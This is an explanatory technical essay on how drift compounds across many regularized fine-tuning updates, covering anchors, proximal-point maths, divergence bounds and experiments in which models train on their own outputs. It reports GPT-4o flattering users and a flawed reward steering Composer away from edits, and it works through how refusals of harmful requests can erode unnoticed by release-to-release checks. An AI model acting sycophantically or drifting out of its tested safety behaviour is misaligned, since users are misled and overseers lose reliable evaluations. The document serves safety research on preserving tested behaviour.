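# Compounding drift across many regularized fine-tuning cycles

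## Repeated fine-tuning with a penalty: the terms needed

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already gone through a first, larger round of training. A developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its outputs, until the model does better on a new dataset. Many developers fine-tune a model repeatedly to add knowledge, correct faults or make it follow users' wishes more closely. One complete round of fine-tuning on one dataset or task is called an update, or cycle, and each update normally starts from the previous update's final weights.

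Training a model on new material can damage what it learned before. To limit the damage, developers often add a term to the training objective that penalizes moving away from an earlier version of the model. This penalty applies to one update at a time, but the changes it allows can accumulate over hundreds of updates.

### Why some behaviour should survive

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrained its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction, turned them into reward signals, adjusted all the weights and tested the new weights for regressions before release. Each cycle took about five hours, so a developer who kept up that pace for a year would make roughly 1,750 updates. At one point, training favoured asking the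 user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, because the reward never penalized Composer for code it did not write. The rate of editing fell until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Small changes can also combine badly inside a single update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that had been limiting this behavior. Compounding in the strict sense requires a chain of releases in which each starts from the last, but OpenAI describes post-training as something it does to a pre-trained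 base model, so its releases need not form such a chain.

Safety behaviour is the usual example of behaviour that should survive every update. A model should still refuse to help with a cyberattack after its developer has taught it tax law. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers train safety behaviour into the same weights that later training changes, and nothing separates the weights that matter for safety from the rest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on even benign datasets can weaken safety behaviour.

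Tests done before release lose value when later updates replace the tested model. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates "unbounded" if they let a model drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested. A penalty on change is one attempt to keep updates bounded.

### The regularized update

Researchers call training with such a penalty regularized. In the simplest form, update number k looks for the weights θ that minimize

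L_k(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − a‖²

Here θ is the list of the model's weights, and L_k(θ) is the loss on the new task, which measures how badly a model with those weights does on the k-th dataset. The anchor, a, is the list of weights of the model version from which the penalty measures change. The squared distance between the two lists, ‖θ − a‖², is the sum of the squared differences between each weight and its counterpart in the anchor. The penalty strength, λ (lambda), sets how strongly the penalty discourages a given change from the anchor. The factor of one half is a convention that simplifies the algebra, since the penalty's pull on each weight then equals λ times the distance the weight has moved from the anchor.

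Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare a penalty of this kind to a spring that ties the weights to an earlier solution, the anchor. Like a spring, the penalty pulls harder the further a weight moves, but it sets no hard limit. A weight moves until going further would add more to the penalty than it takes off the new-task loss. With λ at zero the update is ordinary fine-tuning, while with a very large λ the weights stay almost exactly at the anchor and the model hardly learns the new task.

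The squared distance does not depend on what each weight does in the network. If 1,000 weights each move by 0.01, the squared distance is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, the same as if ten weights each move by 0.1. With λ = 2 the penalty is 0.1 in both cases, even if a refusal depends on those ten weights.

Ordinary weight decay has the same form, with zeros in place of the anchor. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that zero is a poor reference point for fine-tuning because pulling weights toward zero can move them away from their useful starting values. They instead used the pre-trained weights as the anchor for image-recognition networks trained on a large general image collection and then fine-tuned on a smaller specialised one. They recommended this penalty, L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), as the standard baseline.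 They judged it by accuracy on the new task, so their recommendation does not by itself establish that the penalty preserves old behaviour.

The distance may instead be measured between the models' outputs, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the anchor gives each possible output y the probability p(y) and the updated model gives it q(y), then KL(p‖q) is the sum over all y of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it is large when q assigns little probability to outputs that are likely under p.

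If the anchor refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and the updated model refuses it 80% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.037 (with natural logarithms), counting only two outputs, refusing and complying. If the updated model refuses 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, ten times as much. The divergence depends on the inputs used to compute it. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training term that compares the new model's predictions with the previous model's on the current task's inputs. If those inputs are tax questions, such a term does not directly measure changes in the answers to dangerous requests.

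### Three choices of anchor

For a single update, the natural anchor is the model the update starts from. From the second update on, the developer has to choose which model to use as the anchor. Here θ₀ is the original model, for instance the aligned model as first released, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the checkpoints after each update.

A fixed anchor stays the same for every update. It is usually the original model, so a = θ₀ throughout. A weight that moved during update 3 is then still penalized for that movement during update 4. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) uses a fixed anchor within one training run. Its method combines ordinary fine-tuning on example answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers while limiting its departure from a reference model. The reference is a frozen copy of the model at step zero. If the developer began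 a second run from the finished model and froze a new copy, the anchor would move between runs, even though the code would look the same.

With a moving anchor, the developer resets the anchor to the latest checkpoint before each update, so a = θ₁ for update 2, a = θ₂ for update 3, and so on. Every update therefore begins with a penalty of zero, however far the model has already moved from the original. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) used a moving anchor to train models on their own outputs over repeated DPO cycles, with each cycle's starting checkpoint as the reference. In another version, every cycle restarted from the initial model, which also served as the reference, so only the training data carried over between cycles. Because the two versions differ in both starting point and anchor, a difference in their results need not come from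 the anchor alone.

An anchor can also move during an update. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a "hard" form, which replaces the reference with the current model after a set number of training steps, and a "soft" form, which blends a fraction of the current weights into the reference at every step.

The remaining option keeps the latest checkpoint as the anchor but scales the penalty by each weight's importance. The penalty on weight i becomes (λ/2) Sᵢ times its squared change since the last checkpoint, where Sᵢ is the weight's total importance over all tasks so far. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' elastic weight consolidation (EWC) sets the importance using the Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) adapts EWC to store only the latest checkpoint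 and one running total of importance for each weight. A weight that mattered to many earlier tasks incurs a large penalty when it moves, although the penalty is measured from the latest checkpoint rather than from the weight's value when the model learned those tasks.

### Measuring what a model keeps

Researchers track a model through a sequence of updates by testing it on each task after each update and entering the scores in a table. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) sets out this practice for continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another. The table below is an invented example with three tasks. Task 1 could be refusing harmful requests, with "accuracy" meaning the share of such requests that the model refuses. Tasks 2 and 3 could be subjects that the developer adds later.

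| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 80% | – | – |
| After update 2 | 84% | 90% | – |
| After update 3 | 60% | 77% | 85% |

Accuracy just after learning is the average of the diagonal, (80 + 90 + 85) / 3 = 85%. It reflects plasticity, the ability to learn a new task. Final average accuracy is the average of the bottom row, (60 + 77 + 85) / 3 = 74%.

Forgetting is the loss of performance on an earlier task caused by later updates. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compute it as the model's best score on a task before the last update, minus its final score. This gives 84 − 60 = 24 points for task 1 and 90 − 77 = 13 for task 2. Task 3 is excluded because no update followed it, so average forgetting is 18.5 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead start from the score just after learning, which gives 20 and 13 points,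 an average of 16.5. They report it with a minus sign, as negative backward transfer. The two averages differ because the score on task 1 rose during update 2 before it fell. Chaudhry and colleagues chose the best earlier score so that both such a gain and its later loss would count.

The definitions of forgetting also differ slightly in a way that matters when comparing results. Zhang and colleagues, who report all three measures for sequences of 100 tasks, count the final score when finding the best one, so their forgetting is never negative. Chaudhry and colleagues leave the final score out, so their measure is negative when the last update raises an old task's score above its previous best.

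None of these numbers is enough on its own. A model that scored 74% on every task, both right after learning it and at the end, would have the same final average as the model in the table and no forgetting, but it would have learned less. A penalty strong enough to prevent almost any change in the model would also prevent almost all forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, the inability to learn a new task, by comparing the model with a reference model trained on the data of all tasks together. If the reference model scored 91% on task 3, the model in the table would have an intransigence of 6 points on that task.

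For safety behaviour, the column for task 1 matters more than any average, because in a sequence of 100 tasks refusal could fall from 80% to zero and lower the final average by less than one percentage point.

A score for a single task can also hide losses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) count the questions that a model answers correctly before an update and incorrectly afterwards. If 20 questions in 100 go from right to wrong while 20 others go from wrong to right, accuracy does not change. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions would show 25% forgetting between them, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the flips that guessing alone would produce. They also note that a wrong answer after an update may mean that the model still has the knowledge but the question no longer draws it out.

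### Drift and forgetting

Drift is the total change in a model's weights or outputs after many updates, always measured from the original model, whichever anchor the penalty uses. Forgetting is a loss of performance on particular tasks, and it doesn't always increase with drift.

Forgetting often increases as a model's weights move further from their original values. *RAFT* (2026) proposes a method for fine-tuning on specialised subjects. In a small language model, the average relative distance from the original weights was 0.0524 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0458 after the new method, which also preserved general abilities better. This compares only two training recipes on one model, and the paper cautions that distance is not the only factor in forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes as a caveat to its results that 24 training steps on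 one repeated sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, so the better retention after varied examples may partly come from smaller weight changes.

A model can nevertheless drift far without forgetting anything. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on the fact that many settings of a network's weights give the same performance. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so drift in the weights can be large while drift in the outputs is zero. Outputs can also drift without hurting performance, as when a model words all its answers differently but gets as many right as before.

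The opposite case, in which a small weight change alters something important, is more worrying for safety. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a hidden bias, such as a fondness for cats, from training data that doesn't openly express it. The experiments trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Penalizing large values in these weights keeps the model closer to the original. Without a penalty, large adapters trained on 10,000 examples barely acquired the bias. With a well-tuned penalty, they acquired it about as strongly as a much smaller adapter did, or more strongly. These experiments measured the gain of a new trait, not the loss of an old one, but they show that a penalty on weight change can fail to prevent an unwanted change in behaviour and can even strengthen it.

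A model's behaviour and internal state may also change at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on only one. It separately measures whether a model still generates the other language, how its internal representations change and how far its weights move. It distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in representations.

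The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists "drift bounds" among possible rules for models that keep learning after release. These would require a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it strayed too far. If the distance is measured between weights, a harmless rearrangement of the weights could trigger an evaluation, while a fall in refusals might not. Measuring the distance between outputs on harmful requests would detect the fall, but only for requests similar to those in the test.

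## How small permitted changes add up when each update starts from the last

A model with a single weight shows what a moving anchor allows, because one formula describes its path over any number of updates.

### One weight, updated many times

Suppose that the loss on the new data is (a/2)(θ − c)². The optimum, c, is the value of the weight that fits the data best. The curvature, a, sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of c. (From here on, a stands for curvature, and the anchor appears as θ₀ or θ_old.) One update with a moving anchor minimizes

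(a/2)(θ − c)² + (λ/2)(θ − θ_old)²

where θ_old is the weight that the previous update left behind. At the minimum the slopes of the two terms cancel, so a(θ − c) + λ(θ − θ_old) = 0. Solving for θ and subtracting c from both sides gives

θ_new − c = λ/(a + λ) × (θ_old − c)

Every update therefore leaves the same fraction, λ/(a + λ), of the gap between the weight and c. With a = 1 and λ = 9, that fraction is nine tenths, so the first update closes 10% of the gap. After 10 updates on the same data, the weight has closed 65% of the original gap, and after 50 updates it has closed 99.5%. The penalty slows the weight down but doesn't limit how far it goes.

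With a fixed anchor, every update uses θ₀ in place of θ_old. Each update then has the same solution, 10% of the way from θ₀ to c, so the weight is the same after the fiftieth update as after the first.

With a stronger penalty, the weight needs more updates to close the same share of the gap. The table shows how much of the gap has closed, with a = 1. The last column shows the result after a year of updates at Cursor's pace.

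| Penalty strength λ | Fixed anchor, any number of updates | Moving anchor, 1 update | 10 updates | 50 updates | 1,750 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 83% |

At λ = 999, a single update moves the weight only a thousandth of the way to its target. Because each update starts from the last, enough updates toward the same target close most of the gap.

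### The proximal point method

Mathematicians call this procedure the proximal point method. It minimizes a function by repeatedly minimizing the function plus a penalty on the squared distance from the last result. *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm* (Rockafellar, 1976) proved that the method converges for convex functions, meaning those where a straight line between two points of the graph never passes below the graph, provided the function has a minimum and the penalty strength does not grow without limit. If the curvature is at least a in every direction, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most λ/(a + λ), the factor from the one-weight case. The textbook *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) states the same convergence for any constant penalty strength.

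The monograph *Proximal Algorithms* describes the penalty as regularization that "goes away" in the limit, because moving its centre to the latest result keeps it from affecting the final answer. Numerical analysts use this in iterative refinement to solve systems of linear equations that are too unstable to solve directly. They add a small penalty, solve the stabilized system, then centre the penalty on that solution and solve again to remove the error it introduced. A few repetitions are usually enough. A developer who resets the anchor before each update follows the same procedure, but may want the penalty to have a lasting effect.

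The developer can keep the weight from reaching c by raising λ fast enough from one update to the next. According to *Proximal Algorithms*, the method still converges as long as the sum of 1/λ over all updates is infinite. If λ grows in proportion to the update number (9, 18, 27 and so on) and a = 1, the weight still reaches c eventually, though it has closed only 39% of the gap after 50 updates. If λ instead grows with the square of the update number (9, 36, 81 and so on), the weight never closes more than about 16% of the gap. Raising λ also makes the model gradually lose its ability to learn anything else, a problem that also arises when elastic weight consolidation adds up importance over many tasks.

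When a model has many weights, an update moves them faster in some directions than in others. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that predict by a weighted sum of their inputs and learn a sequence of tasks under this penalty. It proves that solving one penalized task completely is equivalent to taking a single gradient step on a modified version of the task's loss. It follows from the paper's formula that, in a direction where the task's loss has curvature s, one update closes s/(s + λ) of the gap between the current weights and the new task's optimum. With λ = 9, it closes 92% of the gap where the curvature is 100, and 0.1% where the curvature is 0.01. In directions that the data do not constrain, the curvature is zero and the update does not move the weights. A penalty strength that looks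 cautious on average can therefore let one update close nearly the whole gap in the directions that the new data determine most sharply.

### How far any loss can take the weights

The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so the convergence theorems do not carry over to it. A weaker limit holds for a loss of any shape. Before an update the model sits at the anchor, where the penalty is zero. If training ends at a point that is no worse on the whole objective, any penalty it has incurred must be no larger than the reduction in the new task's loss. Let D be the largest loss reduction available in one update. Then (λ/2) × distance² ≤ D, and

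distance moved in one update ≤ √(2D/λ)

With D = 0.5 and λ = 100, one update can move the weights by at most 0.1. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of λ, so cutting it to a tenth requires a penalty 100 times stronger.

If T updates use T different tasks, each update can reduce the loss on its own task by up to D, so the limits add up to T√(2D/λ). In the example, 100 updates could move the weights a distance of up to 10. Keeping the total for 100 tasks within the limit for one update would require a λ 10,000 times larger.

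When all T updates use the same loss, they have to share one total reduction, which D now denotes. Each update's squared distance is at most 2/λ times its own share of D, so the squared distances sum to at most 2D/λ. For a given sum of squares, the total distance is greatest when all the steps are equally long. Each step is then √(2D/(Tλ)), and T of them give

total distance after T updates on one loss ≤ √(2TD/λ)

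In the example, 100 repeats of one task could move the weights a distance of at most 1, compared with 10 for 100 different tasks. The one-weight model shows how loose this limit can be. With a = 1 and λ = 9, the limit on the first update is a third of the gap, but the actual update covers only a tenth. From the tenth update on, the limit on total movement is larger than the whole gap, although the weight never moves that far.

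With a fixed anchor, the same argument shows that the weights are at most √(2D/λ) from the original after each update, regardless of the number of updates. Here D is the largest loss reduction possible on any one task, starting from the original model. The bound assumes that each update ends with a loss, including the penalty, no higher than that of the original weights.

### Steady and random pushes

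Drift across different tasks is largest when every update moves the weights in the same direction. If each update moves them a distance s, T updates then move them T × s. Updates in random directions produce less drift, because two random directions in a model with many weights are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add, so the total drift is about √T × s. After 100 updates of length 0.1, the drift is 10 if the directions match and about 1 if they are random.

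Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, give an exact formula for the cases in between. They represent each version of a model as a Gaussian cloud around its weights, narrow in the directions to which the original model's predictions are most sensitive, as measured by Fisher information. The KL divergence between the last cloud and the original is half the squared distance between their centers, weighted by Fisher information. It equals the sum of the single-step divergences multiplied by an alignment factor between 0 and T, the number of steps. The factor is 1 when the steps are perpendicular, T when they are identical, and below 1 when they cancel on balance. The formula holds for any training method, and because it uses only the sum of the steps, it applies equally to steps within one update and to a chain of updates.

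Rostami and colleagues found that consecutive steps of fine-tuning from pre-trained weights pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Those steps came from runs on image tasks, and a run on one dataset has a single goal, so successive updates on unrelated datasets may be much less alike. But an error that recurs in every cycle, like the flaw in Cursor's reward that made Composer edit less and less, pushes the model the same way each time.

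Even a small component shared by every update eventually accounts for most of the drift. Suppose all updates have the same length and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.01. Each update then has a component along a shared direction that is a tenth of its length, and this part grows in proportion to T while the rest grows as √T. After 100 updates the drift is about 14 times the length of one update, compared with 10 for purely random updates. After 1,750 updates it is about 180 times, compared with 42. A developer who compared two successive updates would probably dismiss a similarity of 0.01 as noise.

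The damage to an old task can grow faster than the drift, because near the minimum of the old task's loss, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance. If one update raises the loss by 0.001, 30 equal updates in the same direction raise it by about 0.9, and 30 in mutually perpendicular directions by about 0.03.

### Drift in the outputs

A penalty on outputs has the same problem, though it measures change in a different unit. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's data, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. But KL divergences between successive versions of a model do not add up to the divergence from the first version to the last.

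KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route from A to C on a map is never longer than the route through B. The fall in refusals from 90% to 80% in the earlier example gives a divergence of 0.037 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), and a further fall from 80% to 70% gives 0.026 nats. These sum to 0.062, but the divergence between the versions at 90% and 70% is 0.116.

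Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any one event, such as a refusal, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the KL divergence. An update that stays within 0.02 nats of its anchor can therefore change the probability of any event by at most √0.01 = 0.1.

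With a moving anchor, these changes add up to at most 0.1 per update. After ten updates the limit reaches 1, the largest possible value, and no longer rules anything out. Refusal rates can fall nearly as far as the limit allows. Suppose that only two outputs are possible, refusing and complying, and that each update uses its full 0.02 nats to reduce refusals. A refusal rate of 90% then falls to about 46% after five updates, close to the 40% minimum that Pinsker's inequality allows, and to about 12% after nine. With a fixed anchor and the same allowance, the refusal rate never drops below 80%, or below 83% in this two-output case.

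These figures assume that the developer measures the divergence on harmful requests. Suppose instead that the allowance of 0.02 nats applies to the average over all inputs, that harmful requests make up 1% of them, and that the other answers do not change. The divergence on harmful requests can then reach 2 nats, which is enough to cut refusals from 90% to about 8% in a single update, even with a fixed anchor.

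The growth of KL is easiest to follow for Gaussian distributions. If an update shifts the mean of a Gaussian by m standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged, the divergence is m²/2. After T equal shifts in one direction, the divergence from the original is (Tm)²/2, or T² times that of one step. An update of 0.02 nats shifts the mean by 0.2 standard deviations, so ten such updates in one direction give 2 nats and a hundred give 200. If the shifts are in random directions, the divergence is T times that of one step on average, or 0.2 nats after ten updates.

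Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out the worst case for two steps in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*. If the steps have small divergences ε₁ and ε₂, the total divergence is at most about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂). For equal steps, this is four times the one-step divergence, which agrees with the T² rule. Their exact result also covers large steps, where changes in spread add more divergence than changes in the mean. Two steps of 0.02 nats can produce 0.088 nats in total, and two steps of 1 nat can produce about 8.1.

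For distributions of other shapes, the total has no such ceiling, and two small steps can nearly eliminate a behaviour that was already rare. If the probability of a behaviour falls from 1% to 0.1%, and then to one in a billion, the divergences of the two steps are 0.014 and 0.013 nats. The divergence from the first distribution to the last is 0.151 nats, more than five times the sum of the two steps, and it would be larger if the final probability were lower.

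A developer who compares each release only with the last one won't see this accumulation, because the comparison gives 0.02 nats every time. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) argues for measuring drift from one fixed reference model for a related reason. A locally defined divergence weights each direction of change by the Fisher information at the current weights, so its scale changes as the model does, whereas a fixed reference puts every update on the same scale.

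### The ratchet in reward training

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good answers and often subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. Lambert calls the ideal result the "reward-tilted reference". The trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward/λ)

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, derived the corresponding formula for a penalty that mixes two anchors. A share α of the penalty applies to the original model and the rest to the current one, so the anchor is fixed when α is 1 and moving when α is 0. With a moving anchor, each update multiplies the probabilities by the exponential factor again. After T updates with the same reward, the total factor is exp(T × reward/λ), as if the developer had trained once with a penalty T times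 weaker. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) gives the general form for rewards that vary, in which the exponent sums the reward terms from all updates so far.

Suppose a flawed reward favours complying with a harmful request over refusing it by 0.2λ. The original model refuses 90% of the time, so its odds of refusing are 9 to 1. With a moving anchor, each update multiplies the odds by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, so refusals fall to 88% after one update, 55% after ten and 0.04% after fifty. With a fixed anchor, they stay at 88%. With a mixed anchor and α = 0.1, they fall toward 55% but no further, because the total shift in log-odds can't exceed 1/α times the shift from one fixed-anchor update. So even a small share of a fixed anchor limits drift when the push is constant. The experiments in the next section test whether this holds in real training.

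Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, treat the choice of reference model as a design option. Keeping the original model as the reference confines the search to models near it. Resetting the reference to the latest model at every iteration limits the size of each step, but over many iterations it amounts to optimizing the reward with no penalty. They worked on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and in that setting a developer may want the model to move far from the original.

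According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for training tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the KL penalty toward a reference model. They instead limit how far the model moves from the version that generated its training samples. Developers replace that version as training proceeds, so the limit keeps each step stable but doesn't bound the total drift.

### What a fixed anchor costs

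A fixed anchor limits drift, but it can also erase what the model learned between the original version and the current update. If the new task's loss is convex, the loss plus a squared distance from θ₀, weighted by λ, has exactly one minimum, and its position depends only on the new task, λ and θ₀. A model trained to convergence therefore ends at the same point whether it had learned 49 tasks before or none.

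In the one-weight model, each result is a weighted average. Let task k have its optimum at c_k and let every task have curvature 1, with λ = 9. The fixed anchor gives 0.9θ₀ + 0.1c_T after the last task, T. With a moving anchor, the weight after T tasks is

0.9^T θ₀ + 0.1 × (c_T + 0.9c_(T−1) + 0.81c_(T−2) + …)

where the bracket continues back to the first task. The original weight is the oldest entry in an average that gradually forgets. The table gives the share of each part after 50 tasks.

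| Share of the final weight | Original model | First 49 tasks together | Latest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Moving anchor | 0.5% | 89.5% | 10% |

Under a fixed anchor, the original model's safety training keeps its 90% share, but the tax law that the developer taught in update 12 is gone by the end of update 13. Under a moving anchor, both fade by a tenth with each later update, and the safety training starts fading earlier.

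Reward training with a fixed reference also loses earlier lessons, though convexity plays no part in it, because the ideal model depends only on the reference and the latest reward. One way around this is to train on the old data again. In the procedure of Xiong and colleagues, each iteration adds new examples to a collection and trains on all of it, so earlier lessons are included every time, even with a fixed reference. The developer then has to store the data and pay to train on a collection that grows with every iteration.

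A real neural network's loss can have many minima, and the starting point affects which one training finds. Some earlier learning may therefore survive an update with a fixed anchor, but the argument for convex losses does not show how much.

### Why actual drift can differ from the limits

The limits describe the farthest a penalty lets a model go, but several things can keep it closer, including cancellation between tasks. In the one-weight model with a = 1 and λ = 9, suppose the tasks' optima scatter at random around the original weight with standard deviation σ. Each update pulls the weight toward a new optimum and undoes a tenth of its earlier displacement. The typical distance from the original weight is 0.1σ after one update and levels off at about 0.23σ, whereas growth proportional to √T would have reached 0.7σ after 50 updates. Growth proportional to T for steady drift, or to √T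 for random drift, therefore describes only the early part of a sequence or losses that are almost flat.

Drift also stays bounded if the losses are convex and a single setting of the weights minimizes all of them. Rockafellar showed that, for convex losses, applying the same moving-anchor update to two settings of the weights never moves them farther apart. The updates leave the shared solution unchanged, so the model never gets farther from it than it started. By the triangle inequality, the model's drift can't exceed twice its original distance from that solution, no matter how many updates there are.

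Distance also doesn't measure whether a change matters. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned language models on new tasks with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. In both model families tested, a larger penalty generally reduced beneficial and harmful changes in alignment alike. Without the penalty, some changes appeared to reverse as training continued. The paper suggests that early steps disturb weights that alignment also relies on, while later steps are more specific to the task and let some of the displaced behaviour return.

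Developers rarely train each update to convergence, and stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. Levinstein and colleagues analysed both an explicit penalty and a fixed number of gradient steps per task. In the one-weight model with a = 1, ten gradient steps of size 0.01 with no penalty close 9.6% of the gap, almost the same as a fully trained update with λ = 9. As with the penalty, the weight moves gradually toward c over many updates, so short training runs alone do not bound drift.

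With a fixed anchor, stopping an update early weakens the limit on drift. An update that starts from the last checkpoint and stops halfway may improve on that checkpoint but not on the original model. The distance from the original can then exceed √(2D/λ), where D is the largest loss reduction in one update. The squared distance still grows by at most 2D/λ per update, so the limit after T updates is √(2TD/λ). To keep the tighter limit, a developer has to train each update long enough for the penalty to pull the weights back, or start each update from the original model.

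## Fixed, moving and combined anchors in fine-tuning experiments

In the one-weight model, repeated updates with a moving anchor bring the weight all the way to a target that a fixed anchor would keep it far from. Roe and colleagues ran the language-model experiments that come closest to testing this, training models on their own outputs over many cycles.

### Training models on their own outputs

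The experiments covered seven traits: mystical bliss, harmful advice (labelled "misalignment"), hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, misanthropy, and pessimism about NVIDIA shares. For each run, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples of one trait to produce a "seed" model. They then sampled text from the seed model, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process with each new model.

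A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait from 1 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the trait. A run counted as amplification if the score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. The researchers chose this threshold to stay above the judge's run-to-run noise.

Most of the experiments used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the sampled text. Each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. Traits mostly faded or held steady. Of 270 runs on synthetic documents, which are free-form texts rather than chat answers, 12 amplified the trait: bliss in five, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two.

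Amplification in chat training was also fragile. Qwen3-4B became more superstitious when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 sampled answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait fell almost to zero by cycle 6. Roe and colleagues also used new random seeds to repeat chat runs that had amplified a trait. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the old seed model, but in only one of 170 that retrained it.

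Preference training gave a different result. In each cycle of direct preference optimization (DPO), the preferred answers came from the latest checkpoint and the rejected answers from the initial model. When each cycle started from the latest checkpoint and used it as the reference, luck and bliss scores rose from cycle to cycle across a wide range of settings, and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. When each cycle restarted from the initial model and used that as the reference, the scores mostly stayed level. They did rise in runs with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, but stopped rising after the second cycle.

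Amplification usually damaged the text. After supervised training, the most superstitious model wrote little except lucky emoji. After DPO, the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, but average sentence length collapsed by cycle 4 in a representative run. Coherence fell sharply in three of the DPO runs on luck, all with weak penalties and large datasets. Roe and colleagues consider continued DPO the most worrying setting because a model can become much more biased while still appearing to work.

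### What the comparison leaves open

These results fit the idea that a moving anchor lets drift build up, but they do not establish it, because restarting changes the starting weights as well as the anchor.

The training data also push the model away from where it began, whichever anchor it uses. DPO trains a model to guess which of two answers is the preferred one. Suppose that the preferred answers come from a model that gives answer y the probability p(y), and the rejected answers from a model that gives it q(y). The odds that y₁ rather than y₂ is the preferred answer are then p(y₁)q(y₂) to p(y₂)q(y₁). The DPO loss is lowest when the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

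(reference probability) × (p(y)/q(y))^(1/λ)

where λ is the penalty strength, usually written β in work on DPO. Here p is the latest checkpoint and q is the initial model. Let x be the amount by which a trait's log-odds have already risen since the initial model. One fully trained cycle would change x to x + x/λ with a moving anchor and to x/λ with a fixed one. With λ = 0.1, the rise would grow elevenfold per cycle with the moving anchor and tenfold with the fixed anchor.

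Roe and colleagues tested penalty strengths from 0.025 to 0.4, and the formula predicts rapid growth at all of them, even after restarts. The restarted runs did not show this growth, so training probably stopped far short of the ideal solution the formula assumes. Each cycle in the main experiments made one pass over 40 to 160 pairs in batches of two, or 20 to 80 training steps. A penalty has little effect in such a short run, because the model stays close to the anchor. Each cycle then moves the model a short distance in the same direction, and a restart discards the earlier movement. If this explanation is right, the starting weights account for most of the difference, and a fixed anchor without restarts might have had little effect.

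Two combinations of starting weights and anchor would separate the causes, and the published experiments include neither.

| Each cycle starts from | Reference model (anchor) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | Latest checkpoint | Traits amplified |
| Initial model | Initial model | Mostly no amplification |
| Latest checkpoint | Initial model | Not run |
| Initial model | Latest checkpoint | Not run |

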